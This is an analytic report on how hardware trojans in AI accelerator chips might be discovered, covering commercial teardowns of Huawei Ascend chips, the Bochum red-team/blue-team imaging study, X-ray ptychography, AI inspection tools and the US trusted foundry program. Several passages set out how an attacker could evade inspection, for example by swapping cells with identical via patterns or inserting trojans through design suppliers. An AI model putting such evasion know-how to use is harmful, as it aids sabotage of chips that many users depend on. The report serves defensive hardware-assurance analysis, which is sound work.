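The shallower levels of teardown are routine. TechInsights' work on the 910B in 2024 consisted of package and die analyses. Clients seldom need more than these to learn who made an accelerator, what process was used and how much it cost to make.

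### Why a foundry is easier to identify than a trojan

An analyst trying to identify a die's foundry can cut into the logic almost anywhere, because the foundry's process affects every transistor it makes. A trojan might occupy a few hundred square micrometers or less. If the sampling formula treats the die as the batch and its transistors as the items, close to 100% of the items carry evidence of the foundry, but only a tiny fraction could belong to a trojan.

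CSIS gives the area of the 910B die as 665.61 square millimeters. TSMC's N6 process fits 107.7 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (2026). At that density the die would hold about 70 billion transistors, although the real number is lower because no chip is that dense throughout. If a trojan used 1,000 of the 70 billion, an analyst choosing transistors at random would have to examine about 210 million for a 95% chance of hitting one of them, and would also have to recognize it as part of a trojan.

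Cross-sections fall far short of that number. Ahmad and Wagner's images of standard cells are 562.5 nanometers wide. If the slices were 100 nanometers thick, each would cover about one 12-billionth of an Ascend die's area. Ahmad and Wagner say their fin measurements came from "a handful of cuts", which is enough to compare two manufacturing processes but very unlikely to reveal a small trojan.

A die photograph covers the whole chip but lacks the detail to show small changes. The smallest cores in the Kirin 9030 did 14% more integer work per clock cycle than those in its predecessor, which suggested that their design had changed. But Ahmad and Wagner wrote that they could not "resolve any architectural changes from the die shot alone." If experts can't see a legitimate redesign of a core, they are unlikely to see a few altered cells. They might notice a trojan as large as a core if they could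 compare the chip with an older one or with a public description.

Identifying the foundry and finding altered cells also require different references. TechInsights had already matched another Huawei processor, the Kirin 9000S, to SMIC, and TSMC chips are easy to buy, so it had examples from both foundries to compare with the 910B. To find altered cells, it would have needed Huawei's design file for a cell-by-cell comparison, or a clean chip of the same model.

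Even the easier task of identifying the die's manufacturer left room for argument. Tom's Hardware's article about Kurnalsalts's photographs of the entire die still attributed the 910B to SMIC, as was generally assumed. After TechInsights identified the die as TSMC's, heise online saw three possible explanations: Huawei might have been using chips stockpiled before the ban, TSMC might still have been supplying it directly or through others, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anybody expected. TSMC, which had the production records, matched the die to Sophgo's order. An outsider who suspected a trojan would probably need similar help from the chip's maker.

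The Huawei case is therefore good evidence that laboratories open important accelerators, but very weak evidence about how well they would detect trojans. Suppose laboratories carried out 20 such teardowns of one model a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a small trojan (which may well be too high), and 80% of the finds became known. The teardowns would add 0.016 a year to the discovery rate, or about an 8% chance of discovery over five years.

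### Who pays, and who hears the results

TechInsights sells its analyses to chip designers, foundries, equipment makers, car companies, mobile carriers and governments, and it chooses what to open based on their interests. The July 2024 list that includes the Ascend 910 also offers teardowns of a budget smartwatch, an Oppo phone and the dashboard computer of a Renault. The original Ascend 910 was about five years old by then. A client could presumably commission a search for trojans, but it would cost far more than the usual report and would most likely find nothing that TechInsights could sell to other clients.

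Teardown firms also open few units. Bloomberg's sources mentioned "at least one" 910B, and TechInsights examined "multiple samples" of the 910C. That is enough to answer a question about a whole product line, but far too few to catch a selective trojan.

TechInsights gives its results to paying clients first. It declined to comment on the 910B when the story broke, and the public learned of the die only because people who knew about the report talked to journalists. With the 910C, subscribers had the analyses at least 39 days before the main findings appeared in the press. *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* still directs anyone who wants the details to the company's sales staff or subscription platform.

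Restricted reports can nevertheless have rapid effects. TSMC knew about the 910B finding at least 11 days before the public did, and had cut off the customer by the time the finding became public. An attacker could likewise lose a trojan if someone privately warned the chip's maker. TSMC also notified the US government, even though the affair could be costly. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* mentions a possible fine of $1 billion. A maker that learned of a trojan in its own chips would also have to decide whether to disclose a potentially costly problem, and would have many more customers to tell.

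Publishing teardown findings is also risky for the teardown firm. On October 9, 2025, six days after the news about the 910C, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars it from doing business with organizations and people in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). That could make Chinese accelerators harder for the firm to buy, but it has not stopped the firm's teardowns. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights later took apart a Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max and analyzed its Kirin 9030.

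Competition may lead to more published findings, though mostly about consumer devices. Ahmad and Wagner say SemiAnalysis can regularly release free teardowns of phone and PC chips while concentrating on data-center hardware for its major clients. They also say that TechInsights has invested too little in equipment and that its private-equity owners are selling it, but they work for a rival, and Tom's Hardware found no official confirmation of a sale.

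### Current accelerators

The 910C has the clearest public teardown results of any accelerator on sale in 2025 and 2026, and those results are about who made its parts. SemiAnalysis says it has earned revenue from teardowns of advanced data-center chips, and gives the example of an optical engine, a component that connects chips with light, from an unnamed TSMC customer. No public teardown of a current Nvidia, AMD or Google accelerator appears to show individual circuits, though subscribers may well have package, floorplan and process reports on some of these chips.

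A teardown firm also has less to discover about these companies' chips. Nvidia's use of TSMC is publicly known, so its GPUs are interesting mainly for their cost, packaging and memory. Google's TPUs are harder to obtain, because a firm can't buy the ones Google keeps in its own data centers.

Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, is a more obvious target for a teardown. Epoch AI says it has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the 910C, and expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC. Clients will want to know whether it does, and a few cross-sections should be enough to find out.

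## Academic imaging: the Bochum test on four chips

Teardown firms rarely try to check every cell in a region of a chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, did this on four chips to find out how many small changes an inspector with the design file would catch. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), they reported finding 37 of 40 hidden changes. All three misses were on the chip with the finest features. The regions they examined covered one or two square millimeters each, and an accelerator die is several hundred times larger.

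### Hiding the changes

The chips were made with four generations of manufacturing process, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (a smaller number means finer features). Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed them for his doctorate and sent them out for manufacture, so the group had both the chips and the design files.

The researchers split into a red team, which played the attacker, and a blue team, which played the inspector. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the red team could not add anything to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. Comparing an unmodified chip with an altered file produces the same kind of mismatch as comparing an altered chip with an unmodified file. The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look.

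The red team made ten changes at random positions in each file. Some amounted to putting a working cell in place of filler, which has no logic function and occupies the gaps between a chip's standard cells. An attacker would do this to add circuitry. Other changes swapped one working cell for a different one of the same size. In total, the team changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

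The group's slides are inconsistent about the split between added and replaced cells. The set-up slide lists six added and four replaced cells per chip, but the results list four added and six replaced. The description of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, confirms the split in the results, with four filler-cell replacements and six standard-cell replacements per chip.

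### From a chip to a list of suspect cells

The cells lie beneath many layers of wiring, so the blue team worked from the back of the chip. They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical and photographed the exposed cells in a scanning electron microscope. This spared them from stripping the wiring one layer at a time, but they checked only the cells and not the wiring.

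The microscope took thousands of small, overlapping images, which software stitched together. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 of them. The team then had to align the design file with the picture so that each cell outline fell on the right cell. The stitching had distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid, so they had to correct its perspective as well as its scale and rotation. After that, the software could cut out an image of every cell.

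The software then ran two tests. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring. Filler cells have none, so a via where the design file shows filler is suspicious. To find replaced cells, it used template matching, comparing a reference image of each cell type with every other cell that had the same label in the design file. Because some cell types look much alike, the team added a version that compared only via patterns.

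The reference images came from the chip itself, so the blue team needed only the outlines and type labels of the cells from the design file. A company could therefore have an outside laboratory check its chips without revealing most of the design.

### Results on the four chips

| Chip | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
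| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The detection software took another two to five hours per chip.

The blue team found all 16 added cells. This is encouraging for inspectors because Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, considers added logic the most likely form of trojan. But the samples are small. A method that catches only 83% of added cells would still find 16 out of 16 about one time in 20. For replaced cells at 28 nm, finding three out of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

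A real trojan would probably involve several cells, and an inspector needs to notice only one of them. If each of five replaced cells had an independent 50% chance of detection, the inspector would catch at least one 97% of the time. That figure is too high if the attacker chooses the cells, because all five could share a property that hides them.

At 28 nm the software flagged 367 cells, seven of which had actually changed. Debris and dust affected 161 cells across the four chips. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips, though Becker told COMPAMED, a medical-technology trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

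In the same interview, Becker said the procedure was so complex and expensive that it was worthwhile only when there was already a concrete suspicion. If so, this kind of imaging adds little to the chance of discovering a trojan that has never misbehaved. Its main use would be to prove that a trojan exists after a clue from another source, such as a strange fault or a leak.

### Changes that barely alter the image

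The red team picked its replacements at random, but an attacker could pick them more carefully. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reused the same images to see how much difference that would make.

They first built a better detector. For each cell type, it combines 50 examples into one clean map of the via positions, which removes most of the noise. It then compares each cell with the maps of all the types it might be, and flags the cell if another type fits better than the one in the design file. The detector found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias. (According to the paper's text, false alarms fell on three chips, but its results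 show a fall on only two.) This test was easier than the original because the 2023 study had already published pictures of the changes.

So the three missed cells were visible in the 2023 images, and better software was enough to find them. But Dorschel and colleagues also found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, and the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each. When the researchers tested hypothetical swaps within the five 28 nm pairs, their improved method had very high miss rates. They also altered the design of a small processor, without manufacturing it, and showed that a handful of such swaps could defeat an important security check.

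Similar-looking cells were more common on the newest chip. On a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), the average pair of cells scored between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. The method averages out image noise, so Dorschel and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the cells themselves. They expect similarity to keep increasing in newer processes. That seems plausible, but the evidence is one set of 28 nm cells, and accelerators use processes several generations later with a different type of transistor.

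Some other changes affect the electrical properties of the silicon but not its visible shapes, so ordinary layout images would show little or nothing. Such changes are detectable in principle, since earlier experiments made them visible with special electron-microscope techniques. Dorschel and colleagues expect that capturing such images at consistent quality across a whole die would be costly and difficult. The size of the shared blind spot therefore depends partly on how much inspectors are willing to spend.

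A chip designer can also shrink the blind spot before manufacture by not using cells that have a lookalike. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. On the 28 nm processor, Dorschel and colleagues banned the cells in all five pairs, which increased area by 0.013% and power consumption by 0.022%. These increases are small, but the precaution comes too late for the millions of accelerators already in use.

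### Scaling up to an accelerator

The die of Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters. Applying the 28 nm results to the whole of it gives

- 814 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 846 regions
- 846 × 36 hours ≈ 30,500 hours of imaging, or about 3.5 years
- 846 × 360 ≈ 305,000 false alarms

One microscope would have to run day and night for three and a half years, and the software would falsely flag about 300,000 cells. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, so the false alarms are a smaller problem than the microscope time. The 2026 method for replaced cells would cut the false alarms to roughly 91,000 and the analyst's work to about 250 hours.

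The imaging estimate is probably too low, because the H100 has much finer features than a 28 nm chip. The Bochum team needed about 37 hours per square millimeter at 28 nm and 50 at 40 nm, compared with 16 at 90 nm and 12 at 65 nm. If seeing the H100's cells clearly required pixels half as wide, an inspector would have to record four times as many, which would take 14 years at the same speed per pixel. Each speck of dust would also hide more cells. On the other hand, the false-alarm estimate treats the whole die as logic, but a good part of an accelerator is memory, whose repetitive layout calls for different checks.

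Ten microscopes working in parallel would finish the 3.5-year job in about four months. If the trojan is fleet-wide, ten laboratories could each open their own H100 and image a different tenth of the die. This would be unreliable for a selective trojan, because the laboratory imaging the tenth where the trojan would be might have a clean chip.

At an assumed $100 per microscope hour, the imaging would cost about $3 million, or $12 million with the finer pixels. Nvidia or a government could afford that, but an academic group could hardly afford it for one chip with no sign of anything wrong.

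A targeted search would take much less time. With one microscope working at the 28 nm rate, the inspector could examine 5% of the die in about nine weeks. She could choose the circuits that handle encryption keys, memory access and communication with other chips. If there were a 40% chance that the trojan was in those circuits and a 50% chance that she would notice it there, the search would have a 20% chance of success. If she chose 5% of the die at random, the chance would be 2.5%. The 40% and 50% figures are guesses, and a good attacker would try to anticipate where she would look.

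Accelerators also contain many copies of the same circuits. An H100 has 132 working copies of its main processing core, so an image of one copy would show any change the attacker had made to all of them. To find a change to a single copy, an inspector would need images of every core, but the change would show up as a difference between neighboring cores, even without the design file.

### Looking inside with X-rays

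X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle an inspector can use them to see the transistors and all the wiring without stripping any layers. No existing X-ray lens can resolve structures as small as modern transistors, but ptychography does not need one that can. A machine moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that the illuminated spots overlap, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out which structure would produce all of those patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

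In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and their partners used this technique to image part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers. Their earlier record, from 2017, was 15 nanometers. The institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that a slight wobble in the beam had been blurring the images. The team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, grouped those taken with the beam in the same position, and added up each group.

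The researchers had used an ion beam to cut out a piece of the chip less than 5 micrometers across. The X-rays did not damage this sample, but preparing it destroyed the chip.

The team recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each element is a cube with 4-nanometer sides, the rate was about 0.0009 cubic micrometers per second, or 130 cubic micrometers in the 40 hours that Physics Today (2024) gives for collecting the data, which fits the size of the sample. An 814-square-millimeter die imaged to a depth of 5 micrometers has a volume of about 4 billion cubic micrometers. Imaging it with the same instrument would take about 144,000 years.

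An inspector could scan faster by accepting a coarser image. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube with 20-micrometer sides in less than three hours. At that speed, a die would take up to 174 years. Their fastest flat scans covered 273 square micrometers per second, fast enough to cover the whole die in about five weeks. But a flat scan superimposes all the chip's layers, and a fast scan is useful only if it is sharp enough to tell one cell from another.

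A related method, laminography, works on flat pieces of chip, so researchers don't have to cut out a tiny pillar. The Swiss group used it to image a chip from a 16 nm process at a resolution of 18.9 nm. According to *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* (Tom's Hardware), researchers have since applied it to AMD Ryzen processors made with TSMC's 7 nm process, and it can reach a depth of about 5 micrometers.

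#### Progress since 2024

The Swiss X-ray source reopened in August 2025 after an upgrade. It should supply up to 100 times as many useful X-rays for ptychography, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*. In theory, this would cut the 40 hours to about one. Ana Diaz, a scientist at the facility, cautioned that researchers still had to work out how to use the stronger beam efficiently. Even with the full hundredfold gain, scanning a die at 4 nanometers would take more than 1,400 years.

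More recent work has changed little. In *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, Holler (2026) still cited the 4-nanometer image as the group's achievement with semiconductors, and described new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the stronger beam. *BeST* (November 2026) reported a scan of part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a German X-ray source. The resulting image was made up of cubes 8.8 nanometers wide, but the researchers first had to expose the die and thin it from the back.

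The Swiss researchers Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that their method was too slow for large-scale work on microchips. They proposed to speed it up by using the regular geometry of circuits, which could let them produce the same image from less data.

All of these experiments need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Commercial laboratory scanners typically resolve only 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), and a standard cell in a modern chip is smaller than that. For failure analysis, the chip industry wants results within about a day, but it has no good way to get sharper images quickly in-house without damaging the chip.

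For now, ptychography looks more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching. If an electron microscope revealed a strange cell in one H100, an inspector could cut the same spot out of a second unit and examine its wiring in three dimensions. At the 2024 speed, the scan would take less than two days of X-ray time. It would also give skeptics evidence from a second chip and a different instrument.

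### Stacked dies and wiring on the back

The Bochum method relies on the back of the die being plain silicon, as it is in most chips. Backside power delivery puts the chip's power wiring there. Intel uses it in its 18A process, and TSMC has announced it for A16, a process for data-center chips. The transistors in such a chip have wiring on both sides, so an inspector would have to remove metal layers to see the cells from the back, and uneven removal could damage the cells. No public study appears to have repeated the Bochum test on such a chip.

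Stacking causes a different problem. In AMD's MI300 accelerators, for example, computing dies sit on top of other dies. To reach the lower die with an electron microscope, an inspector has to remove the upper one and may destroy it. If every unit in the fleet contains the trojan, she can use a different unit for each level, so stacking mainly adds work. It also adds silicon to search, since a trojan could be in any of the dies.

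X-rays can pass through the whole stack, but every layer contributes to the image. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) is about CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging accelerator dies with their memory. It warns that layered structures and materials of similar density can obscure defects, distort measurements and make inspection slower and more expensive. The defects it covers are manufacturing defects in the package, which are generally much larger than a changed cell. The paper suggests that designers consider inspection when they lay out the package, and proposes using AI to find which design choices produce the clearest X-ray images.

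### AI that reads chip images

Most recent AI work on finished chips concerns segmentation, or marking which parts of a microscope image are wires, vias or transistor regions. An inspector needs segmentation to check the wiring, which the Bochum test left out. A single segmentation error that breaks or merges a line can change the function of the reconstructed circuit.

An AI model trained on one layer of one chip often performs poorly on other chips, and may fail on the next layer or on images from another microscope. *SAMSEM* (2026) adapts Segment Anything Model 2, a general image model from Meta, to trace metal lines on chips that were not in its training data, without retraining or manual adjustment. This could save a lot of preparation for an accelerator with more than a dozen wiring layers.

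Training data is another obstacle, because companies treat detailed images of their chips as confidential. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses artificial images to address this. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a model on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Either approach could help inspectors who would never share their images with each other. It could also make them less independent, since laboratories that use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

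None of these three papers reports a blind search for trojans in a current accelerator. Their methods reduce the work of analyzing images, but taking the images accounts for most of the time in the H100 calculation. AI could also sort the 300,000 false alarms, saving an analyst months of work, but it could not tell two cells apart if the image shows no difference between them.

### AI that reads design code

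Other AI tools look for trojans in the hardware description code, before the chip is made. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether a piece of code contains a trojan and, if so, which lines are responsible. That could help a company check a circuit block it has bought from a supplier.

Researchers at the University of Florida have built VeriChat, an assistant that answers questions about chip security and runs checks on a design. *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a demonstration in which the team hid a backdoor in a small encryption circuit. VeriChat flagged the unnecessary memory elements, reproduced the leak of the secret key in eight clock cycles and proved mathematically that the circuit could reveal it. The user did not need to know there was a backdoor. But the team had planted the backdoor itself, in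 a small block of code. In a separate test, about one in eight of VeriChat's answers was wrong.

A chip's code is turned into a layout before manufacture, and designers can try to make that layout harder to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four competing teams totaling 23 designers tried to secure layouts for a 7 nm process, while three attackers looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the best-optimized layouts kept some weaknesses. The exercise took place before manufacture, so it did not test how many of the resulting trojans a microscope would have caught.

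AI has made it much easier to check design code at scale, but these checks cannot catch a trojan that the foundry added. Finding one of those still requires someone to open an accelerator and spend months examining it under a microscope.

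## Government inspection: the US trusted foundry program

A government worried about its chips could pay for months of microscope work. The United States has run the trusted foundry program to guard against tampering with military chips since 2004, but the program mostly vets the companies that make the chips, and separate laboratories open the chips to inspect them. The program doesn't cover any leading AI accelerator.

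### Why the program began

From 1990, an American chipmaker ran a laboratory for the National Security Agency (NSA) to supply the defense community, as Blessing recounts in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). According to *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a Department of Defense report to Congress, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called in October 2003 for the department to identify trusted sources of custom chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, and to develop ways of checking the chips. The department and the NSA started the trusted foundry program in 2004, with IBM as the only foundry, and the department later extended it to companies that design, package and test chips.

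IBM then left the business, paying GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion in 2014 to take over its chip manufacturing, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). (Congress ordered this review, and Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, led its panel of 27 experts.) The main investor in GlobalFoundries was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, and members of a U.S. House committee objected that the military's only American source of leading-edge chips was passing to a foreign-owned company. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on processes finer than 12 nanometers, so the program lost access to leading-edge chips.

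### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits the program's suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a set of slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference, lists the requirements. A supplier needs security-cleared staff and buildings, quality management, process controls, internal and external audits, and a chain-of-custody plan that covers everyone who handles the chips between design and delivery.

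The supplier pays for this security. A buyer still has to request the trusted process in the contract, because an accredited company may handle other orders without it.

None of these requirements involves looking at a circuit. A custody log records where a wafer has been and who handled it, so it can't be used to check whether the mask matched the customer's design file. Coleman's panel wrote that the program rests on an unverified assumption that good commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering. The panel saw the program's main benefit as keeping classified designs away from people without clearance.

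The Department of Defense told Congress that conventional tests catch damaged markings and crude counterfeits but "will not uncover intentional and surreptitiously implanted flaws". To find those, a laboratory has to strip and image the chip's layers or analyze its electrical and thermal signals. Several military organizations do this when a weapons program identifies a weakness or a threat in its supply chain. Silicon inspection therefore tends to happen when someone already suspects a problem, which is also when Steffen Becker of the Bochum team thought it worthwhile.

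Secrecy also makes a trojan less likely to be discovered. DMEA expects trusted suppliers to protect their chips from unauthorized reverse engineering, which makes the chips harder for an enemy to study but also excludes the teardown firms and academics who might notice something wrong. Nearly all discoveries in custom military chips would therefore have to come from the government and its contractors.

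### How far the program reaches

In July 2014 the program had 62 accredited facilities, including 17 foundries. By September 2023 it had 83 suppliers, including 16 foundries, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023). The same slides list 51 companies, four government organizations and three universities, which leaves 25 suppliers unexplained. The suppliers held 193 accreditations in nine kinds of service, such as design, mask making, packaging and testing.

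The most advanced accredited process is GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process, which DMEA approved in March 2023. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything finer, and the NDIA slides of October 2024 still show 12 nanometers as the limit. Nvidia, AMD and Google use finer TSMC processes for their leading accelerators, so those chips are outside the program. GlobalFoundries is unlikely to change this, because its ten-year DMEA contract, worth up to $3.13 billion, covers only processes of 12 nanometers and larger.

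The program also does not cover most of the chips the military buys. Its main rule applies to chips designed or made specially for military use, which were less than 2% of the Defense Department's chip purchases in 2014. An accelerator for a military data center would normally be an off-the-shelf part, and for these the department recommended buying from American manufacturers and authorized distributors where practical. This makes a counterfeit or swapped chip less likely, but it does not protect against a trojan that the foundry put in every genuine unit.

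Buyers can also hide that a chip is for the military, a practice the Department of Defense calls a blind buy. This would help against a selective trojan aimed at government customers, since the attacker would not know which units to alter, but not against a fleet-wide trojan.

#### Newer production in the United States

The Defense Department's chip orders are too small and too varied to justify the cost of building its own leading-edge factory, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The department instead signed an agreement with Intel for commercial foundry services in 2021, and in 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program meant to supply leading-edge chips. Neither arrangement appears to have produced a leading AI accelerator.

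Making the chips in the US would make it easier for American investigators to question staff and seize records, and perhaps harder for a foreign state to coerce the foundry. But the Potomac Institute (2024) warns that manufacturing in the US does not by itself guarantee that chips are free of malicious additions. A trojan in a circuit block bought from an outside supplier would pass through a factory in Arizona as easily as through one in Taiwan.

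### From trusted suppliers to evidence

The department's newer approach, originally called microelectronics quantifiable assurance, is to collect evidence about how each chip was designed and made. Leading-edge foundries already record a great deal about every lot of wafers, because small variations can ruin the chips. Government analysts could use these records to look for tampering. An unexpected delay might have given somebody time to interfere with a lot, and unusual process settings might mean that somebody treated it differently.

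The department tried this in a pilot with three custom chips, two from BAE and one from Raytheon. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries made the third. Both foundries delivered the data, and the reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, both of which can result from honest mistakes. According to Coleman's panel, the companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier, and the volume of data made analysis daunting. The pilot did not cover off-the-shelf chips.

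Production records have two weaknesses for detecting a fleet-wide trojan. If the masks for every lot contain the change, no lot stands out. The records also come from the foundry, so a foundry that took part in the attack could presumably falsify them.

| Method | What it examines | Best suited to catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Staff, buildings and custody records | Stolen designs and swapped chips | Changes by cleared insiders |
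| Production data | Design and factory records | Lots that somebody treated differently | Changes common to every lot |
| Silicon inspection | Circuits in a few finished chips | Differences from the design file | Trojans already in the design file |

Coleman's panel rated tampering as unlikely during mask making and wafer fabrication, and much more likely during design, packaging, testing and configuration. It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a leading-edge chip in the factory without detection, so the department should spend its money elsewhere. The panel based this conclusion on expert judgment rather than a test. The conclusion is more convincing for a lone saboteur, whom the foundry's own checks might well catch, than for a foundry acting on a government's orders. If the panel is right, a sensible attacker would work through the designer or a supplier of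 circuit blocks, and the trojan would then also be in the golden reference.

The panel also objected to the word "quantifiable", because nobody can measure assurance. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction to its own organizations, uses the term "evidence-based assurance" instead. Under the instruction, custom chips should still come from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise, a buyer can rely on evidence or on another risk-based method that the head of the buyer's organization approves. The evidence can include test results, security features and the supplier's accreditation, but the instruction does not require anybody to open a chip.

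### The hardware assurance laboratories

The department's inspection laboratories belong to a network called the Joint Federated Assurance Center. Its purpose, under the U.S. Code's *Joint Federated Assurance Center* section, is to help ensure that military hardware and software are free of intentional and unintentional vulnerabilities. The NSA runs one of the laboratories and says the network helps military programs detect, analyze and fix such vulnerabilities.

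In public, the laboratories mostly issue guidance. In July 2022 the NSA (2022) defined three levels of assurance for custom chips. On August 25, 2026 the agency released a catalog of threats to such chips and a guide to the first level, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology. Guides to the other two levels are still to come.

Coleman's panel doubted that the laboratories could handle leading-edge chips. It found that the national security community lacked the necessary tools, standards, techniques and workforce, and that many military programs did not know what the laboratories could do. The department's research office was funding the equivalent of 215 full-time staff for technical work on chip assurance, 134 of them contractors. Its pilot programs, including the one with the three custom chips, had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff. Examining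 one H100 would take years of microscope time even at the speed of the Bochum test, so a laboratory would have to set aside a good deal of other work.

### What official audits found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the supplier program in 2015. GAO testified later that year that the Department of Defense (DoD) faced challenges in getting trusted leading-edge chips. DoD judged some information in the underlying report too sensitive to publish. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) found that DMEA was generally meeting customers' requests for chips.

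Two other GAO audits covered the supply chain as a whole. The first found that the department had fully implemented four of seven basic practices for managing risks in the supply of information technology, and partially implemented the other three. The second, GAO (2025), found that the department had more than 200,000 suppliers but little insight into the vast majority of them, and that its efforts to learn more were uncoordinated.

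These findings concern supply and management. To estimate the government's contribution to the discovery rate, an outsider would need to know how many chips the laboratories open each year and how often they catch a trojan planted as a test. No public audit appears to give either figure. The department told Congress in 2014 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had completed more than 1,678 threat assessments, but these covered suppliers rather than chips.

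### Germany's plan to verify the chip itself

In a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, Sisejkovic and colleagues start from the opposite assumption and treat every point where an outsider handles a design as a vulnerability, whatever the outsider's credentials. The German government also funded research on trustworthy electronics from 2021 to 2024.

*Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, recommends two long-term goals. The first is a way to recover a chip's circuit automatically, without errors and without destroying the chip. The second is equivalence checking all the way from the original specification to the finished product. Together these would let inspectors check every accelerator and leave it usable, so a selective trojan could no longer escape by being absent from the sample. The study looks 10 to 15 years ahead, which may be optimistic for accelerators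 because X-ray scanning is still so slow.

In the meantime, the researchers favor protections such as logic locking. The designer adds circuitry that makes the chip work properly only with a secret key, which the foundry never receives. This should make the design harder to understand and a tailored trojan harder to build. Hensoldt Cyber, the company behind the German study, has produced a processor that uses logic locking. But the method has a serious limitation for accelerators. Reimann and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have extracted keys from working chips, and that without secure key storage logic locking does little for chips sold in large numbers.

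### What a government would do with a finding

If a government laboratory found a trojan in an accelerator, the government could warn the maker, warn only its own agencies, or stay silent. Suppose government laboratories would find the trojan at a rate of 0.10 a year, and everyone else combined would find and publish it at a rate of 0.05 a year. Suppose also that a warned maker would tell its customers, and that any owner who knew about the trojan could block it. The table shows the chance that the attacker loses access within five years.

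| Government's choice | Access to private companies' chips | Access to the government's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the maker | 53% | 53% |
| Warn only its own agencies | 22% | 53% |
| Stay silent | 22% | 22% |

Whichever choice the government makes, there is a 53% chance that somebody has found the trojan. The attacker can't infer from a lack of news that it is still undiscovered. This is a particular problem for an attacker saving the trojan for a crisis, because by then the other side may be monitoring it or using it to pass on false information.

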